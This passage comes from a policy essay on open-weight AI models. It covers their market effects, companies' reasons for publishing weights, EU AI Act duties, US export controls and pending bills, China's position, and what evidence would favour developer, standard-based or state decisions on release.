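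The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 fits this view. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Contracts that track the expected value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. Investors seem to have expected a strong open model to hurt other companies that sell little besides models more than it would hurt the American leaders. This evidence is weak, because the renewed war between the US and Iran and a general fall in chip shares also moved prices that week, and the Anthropic and OpenAI contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges.

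OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Lambert, in another Interconnects essay, expects a few companies to dominate the frontier while a much larger number share the income from open models. If he is right, people who want many businesses to profit from AI will be fairly satisfied, but those who worry about who controls the most capable systems will not.

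### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Training a model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights gives up some income. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so a company needs a longer-term reason to publish.

Habibi argues that a company with many products that use AI gains when outsiders improve its model, because it can build the improvements into those products. A company that sells only access to a model gains less from publishing it and loses more. Habibi also compared 86 models and found that developers were less likely to publish a model that was far ahead of the best open one. For each extra 10 points of lead on a 100-point test, the chance of publication was 10 or 11 percentage points lower. This is a correlation among models released up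 to early 2024, but it suggests that companies may stop publishing once they have something exceptional to sell.

Chinese developers have a further reason to publish weights, because foreign customers who may not trust them enough to send data to their servers may still accept a model they can run themselves. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". This reason will weaken if customers come to trust these developers. The Chinese government has also been considering export limits on the country's best models.

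A company's commitment to openness can change, as Meta's has. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg said he did not expect Llama to earn much in the near term but wanted to build the technology into every Meta product. That July the company allowed commercial use of Llama 2. Yann LeCun, then its head of AI, later celebrated "an explosion of applications" built on open models, according to The Decoder's *Open source AI models pose no greater risks than closed models*. By August 2025, as Brooks noted, Meta was moving towards keeping its most advanced models closed. Its licence terms have since become more generous, but users can no longer count on getting its best model.

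### Open rivals and the race to the frontier

Critics of open release worry that cheap open models push leading companies to rush. If customers can soon get a similar model for a tenth of the price, a developer has only a few months to earn back what it spent on training. That gives it a reason to release sooner and leaves it less money for safety. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel, expects strong open models to reduce the leading companies' profit margins, according to StrictlyVC's *Judge Hits Pause on Paramount Skydance’s $110B Acquisition of Warner Bros*. Taboga reports that American companies responded to Kimi K3 with a series of quick releases.

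The same pressure could slow the race. Training a frontier model becomes a worse investment if someone else will soon give away an equivalent, so investors may eventually pay for fewer such models. They showed little sign of this in the first half of 2026, when they put large sums into OpenAI and Anthropic. Closed companies also compete with each other. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, so they would have had reason to hurry even without open rivals.

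How far open developers can advance the frontier depends partly on whether they can make progress without copying closed models. Artzi suggests that if the accusations of large-scale distillation are true, open models are mostly "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of copying on an industrial scale. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would benefit from action against such copying, nevertheless wrote that copying could not explain away Kimi K3's performance.

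Taboga gives a reason why copying may work poorly for long tasks. A model that learns only from another's good answers has little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a chance ε of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in T steps is

**1 − (1 − ε)^T**

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Models trained by trial and error learn to recover from their errors, a skill that is harder to learn from another model's answers. The formula exaggerates the problem, because real errors are not independent and developers can train a copied model further. But if Taboga is broadly right, closed companies will keep more of their lead in the long tasks that customers pay most for, and will face less competition from open rivals there.

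Competition can also encourage some spending on safety. Banks, hospitals and governments pay for careful data handling, audits and a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, so a closed company can justify its higher price by offering them. But these customers are paying to protect themselves, and they gain little from a company's work to stop a stranger from making a biological weapon. A developer facing a much cheaper rival may therefore struggle to fund that work.

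None of these economists measured what companies spend on safety, so any claim about whether open models have reduced that spending is a guess. Developers could publish how many staff and how much computing power they devote to safety each year. Outsiders could then see whether those figures fall when a strong open rival appears.

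## Who decides whether weights may be published

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Under common standards they would still decide, but they or an auditor would have to judge every model by the same tests. A state could go further and forbid a release or require permission for it.

If each developer decides for itself whether to publish, one misjudgment is enough to release a dangerous model, even if all of them are careful. Suppose six companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A regulator with the same error rate that made one decision for all six would wrongly allow publication only 10% of the time. But if it wrongly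 blocked a useful model, no other developer could publish one like it.

### European rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get permission to publish a model. It exempts them from some duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires some users to buy a separate licence, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail.

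The exemption makes sense because people who can examine an open model themselves need less paperwork from its developer. But being able to examine a dangerous model does not make it safer, so the exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is very likely over the limit.

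Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Several of the code's measures depend on control that developers lose when they publish a model's weights.

| What the code asks for | What an open-weight developer can do after release |
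|---|---|
| Monitor the model for new risks | Read research and public reports, but not private users' prompts |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning of them | Report those that somebody mentions |
| Use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning | Publish a better version, which attackers can ignore |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk becomes unacceptable | Take down its own copy |

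A developer that takes the code seriously therefore has to do nearly all of this work before release. The code allows for this and lists withholding the download at first as one way to reduce risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, including through download sites. A fine would worry Alibaba, which does business there, more than it would worry a small laboratory with no European customers or assets.

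Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, so a developer can't count on escaping its duties by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

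Six months later another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued export controls on the weights of some advanced models. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left out open-weight ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to publish them for everybody. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open development outside the controls. The rule still made sense as a measure against theft and private transfers, since few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid applying for a licence. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

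The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by telling agencies to encourage open models, partly so that the world would build on American ones. It said the decision to publish was the developer's. The next month Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, indicated that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

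The government took a larger role once models became much better at hacking. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up what the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) describes as a voluntary review of frontier models. The order gives the government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Companies have found it hard to refuse in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a few trusted partners, then launched it widely after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that government approval has become normal practice.

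Thirty days of testing would be more valuable before an open release, because the developer can't withdraw published weights. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should go through the same review. It treats publishing the weights as a business decision that should not excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. But the order does not bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which publish many of the models that worry the government most.

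### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The department did this because of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

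According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it. The legal basis is not obvious, because when a foreigner uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Within a week, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress asked the department which legal powers, technical evaluations and review process it had relied on (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

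Whatever its legal merits, the order took the models away from every attacker and customer at once. The government could not have done this with published models. A bill that Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in July could not take published models out of use either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

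The order also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, though the weights reached Hugging Face only on 16 June. Lawfare calls this "the market's reply". Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order could have influenced the advertising at most. The concern about customers is still reasonable. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators warned that "ad hoc and unpredictable" controls gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

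### What export controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they target the right chokepoints. American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has published without restrictions. The government could change this for future models, but developers might challenge the new rules as a limit on free speech. Around 2000, American appeals courts treated encryption source code as a form of speech. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote.

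| Where a control could apply | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | Make it harder for foreign developers to train large models, and for some users to run them | Chips people already have, smuggled chips and Chinese ones |
| An American developer's decision to publish | Stop or delay the release, if the rules changed | Foreign developers |
| Access to an open model through an American host | Cut off particular countries or users | Foreign hosts and private copies |
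| Weights that people have already downloaded | Almost nothing | Nearly every copy |

Uren reports that in July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible. American companies generally need a licence to supply technology to a business on that list. Listing Moonshot could therefore cut its access to American chips and software, but would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. This did not stop the company from publishing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though it might have published better models if it had been able to buy American chips freely.

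*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, proposes abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models. That wouldn't help against a criminal group running a model on its own eight GPUs. Chip controls might at least make those GPUs more expensive.

### Bills since the November elections

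Three bills before Congress would turn the government's informal influence into law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | How far the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
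| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. One of them, Sara Jacobs, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could pass stricter laws, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, they will pass today's best proprietary models about a year before these measures apply.

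The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how hard it is to write such a law for open weights. It treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the developer has already sold the model through an API. Its definition of that risk excludes information that people can get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that an earlier open model gives them too. This would stop developers from justifying many small increases in risk because each looks harmless compared with the last release.

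The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European limit. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that limit, more than four times Alibaba's figure for Qwen3. The bill might still have covered Kimi K3, because later training by trial and error also counts towards the total. But it could easily have missed some of the most capable open models. The regulator could raise the limit but not lower it, so the bill would cover fewer dangerous models as developers learned to train equally dangerous ones with less computing power.

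The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that under the bill's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's use or release of a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day. A suspension could prevent a release if it were ordered before the weights were published. If it were ordered afterwards, it would bind the developer but apparently not a hosting company that had never trained a frontier model itself.

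Other politicians and lobbyists want to protect or promote open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees made similar recommendations in November. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect open-weight developers that meet set conditions. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked Congress on 2 December to preserve access to these models. Many of the software companies it represents save money by using them.

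More regulation can serve a company's commercial interests. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. Such licences could also keep out its poorer rivals.

### Openness and control in China

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as unconditional support. Xi's next point was about security and control, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control, and has not decided how to balance them.

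Chinese guidance leaves room for developers to publish weights or withhold them. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers the risks of AI helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, of humans losing control of AI, and of flaws in open-source models spreading to products built on them. It sets no penalties of its own. China's binding rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply mainly to services for the Chinese public, so a company that publishes weights for foreign users faces fewer formal demands than one that runs a public chatbot in China.

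The Chinese government could still stop a release, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open models bring China foreign users, goodwill and possibly customers for its cloud companies. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve many customers while training the next model. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because Chinese internet users already face identity checks and surveillance, and the best models need expensive hardware. Hacking that damages Chinese interests seems a more likely reason for a clampdown.

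In July, Uren suspected that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was ending, because Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 five weeks later. The release shows that a big increase in hacking ability was not enough by itself to make the government intervene, though it does not refute Uren's suspicion.

### If a limit in one country moves publication to another

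Many opponents of restrictions argue that a ban would only lead people to download models from other countries. A commentary in Just Security says that ending American open releases probably would not slow China, and would steer the world towards Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that the Chinese models might be more dangerous than the American ones they replaced.

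How much a national limit achieves depends mostly on how long it takes for an equivalent model to appear elsewhere:

**harm avoided = added harm per month × months until someone else publishes an equivalent**

For most American open models today, that time is zero. The House committees found six Chinese models ahead of the best American one, so banning the American model would hurt its users somewhat and deny attackers very little. The argument is much weaker for a model that is ahead of every open one. If Anthropic wanted to publish Mythos 5, a government that blocked the release would give defenders extra months, even if China did nothing.

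An agreement between the United States and China could gain more time. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and developers in France and the United Kingdom one each. The two governments could therefore restrain most of the important developers, at least until training became cheap enough for others. Each could also check that the other was complying, because nobody can secretly publish weights to the whole world. It would be harder to tell whether a company had leaked a model on purpose, or whether a government had chosen not to look for the culprit.

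A bigger obstacle is that China would give up one of its best ways of winning users abroad, while American companies would keep selling closed models. Hedlin argues that the United States should build strong open models too, so that both sides have something to limit and the proposal does not look like an attack on Chinese industry. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards, and prefer such models for some of its own work. Companies with closed models could also sell open developers the right to train on those models' answers.

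Under his plan, developers would publish more capable open models before any agreement existed to limit them. He hopes that American researchers will find safeguards that users can't easily remove, and share them with China as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. No such safeguard exists yet for hacking. The payments would therefore need a safety standard strict enough to exclude a very capable model, but excluding it would defeat part of their purpose if Chinese developers published one anyway.

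### Evidence that would favour each way of deciding

The case for leaving the decision to developers would be stronger if their risk assessments proved accurate. Independent testers could check this by comparing a company's rating of its model before release with what they find six months later, after people have modified the model. If companies rarely underestimate the danger, a regulator would add little except delay. The comparison should include models that developers chose not to publish, or it will miss cases where they were too cautious.

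A common standard works only if different people applying it reach the same answer. To test this, several auditors could assess the same model separately, without knowing who made it or what the others concluded. If they disagreed about whether it was safe to publish, developers could use the standard to justify whatever they already wanted to do. The European code will also provide some evidence if the Commission publishes enough about its evaluations to show whether companies that signed the code assessed their models better than those that did not.

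The case for state control would be stronger if government reviews quickly found serious dangers that developers had missed. The American administration could publish how many models it has reviewed under the June order, how long each review took and how often the result changed a release. The 12 June order has so far done little to support the case for state control, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including an open one, could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. A record of well-founded decisions would also help ease the fear that governments will use safety as an excuse to favour certain companies or silence critics.

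The most useful evidence about international limits would come from how governments and the developer handle the next open model that is clearly more dangerous than GLM-5.3. If the Chinese government delays the release or asks for outside tests, an international agreement is worth pursuing even if it puts American companies at some disadvantage. If several governments warn against the release and the developer publishes the weights anyway, funding software patching and the screening of DNA orders will probably do more good than another national ban.
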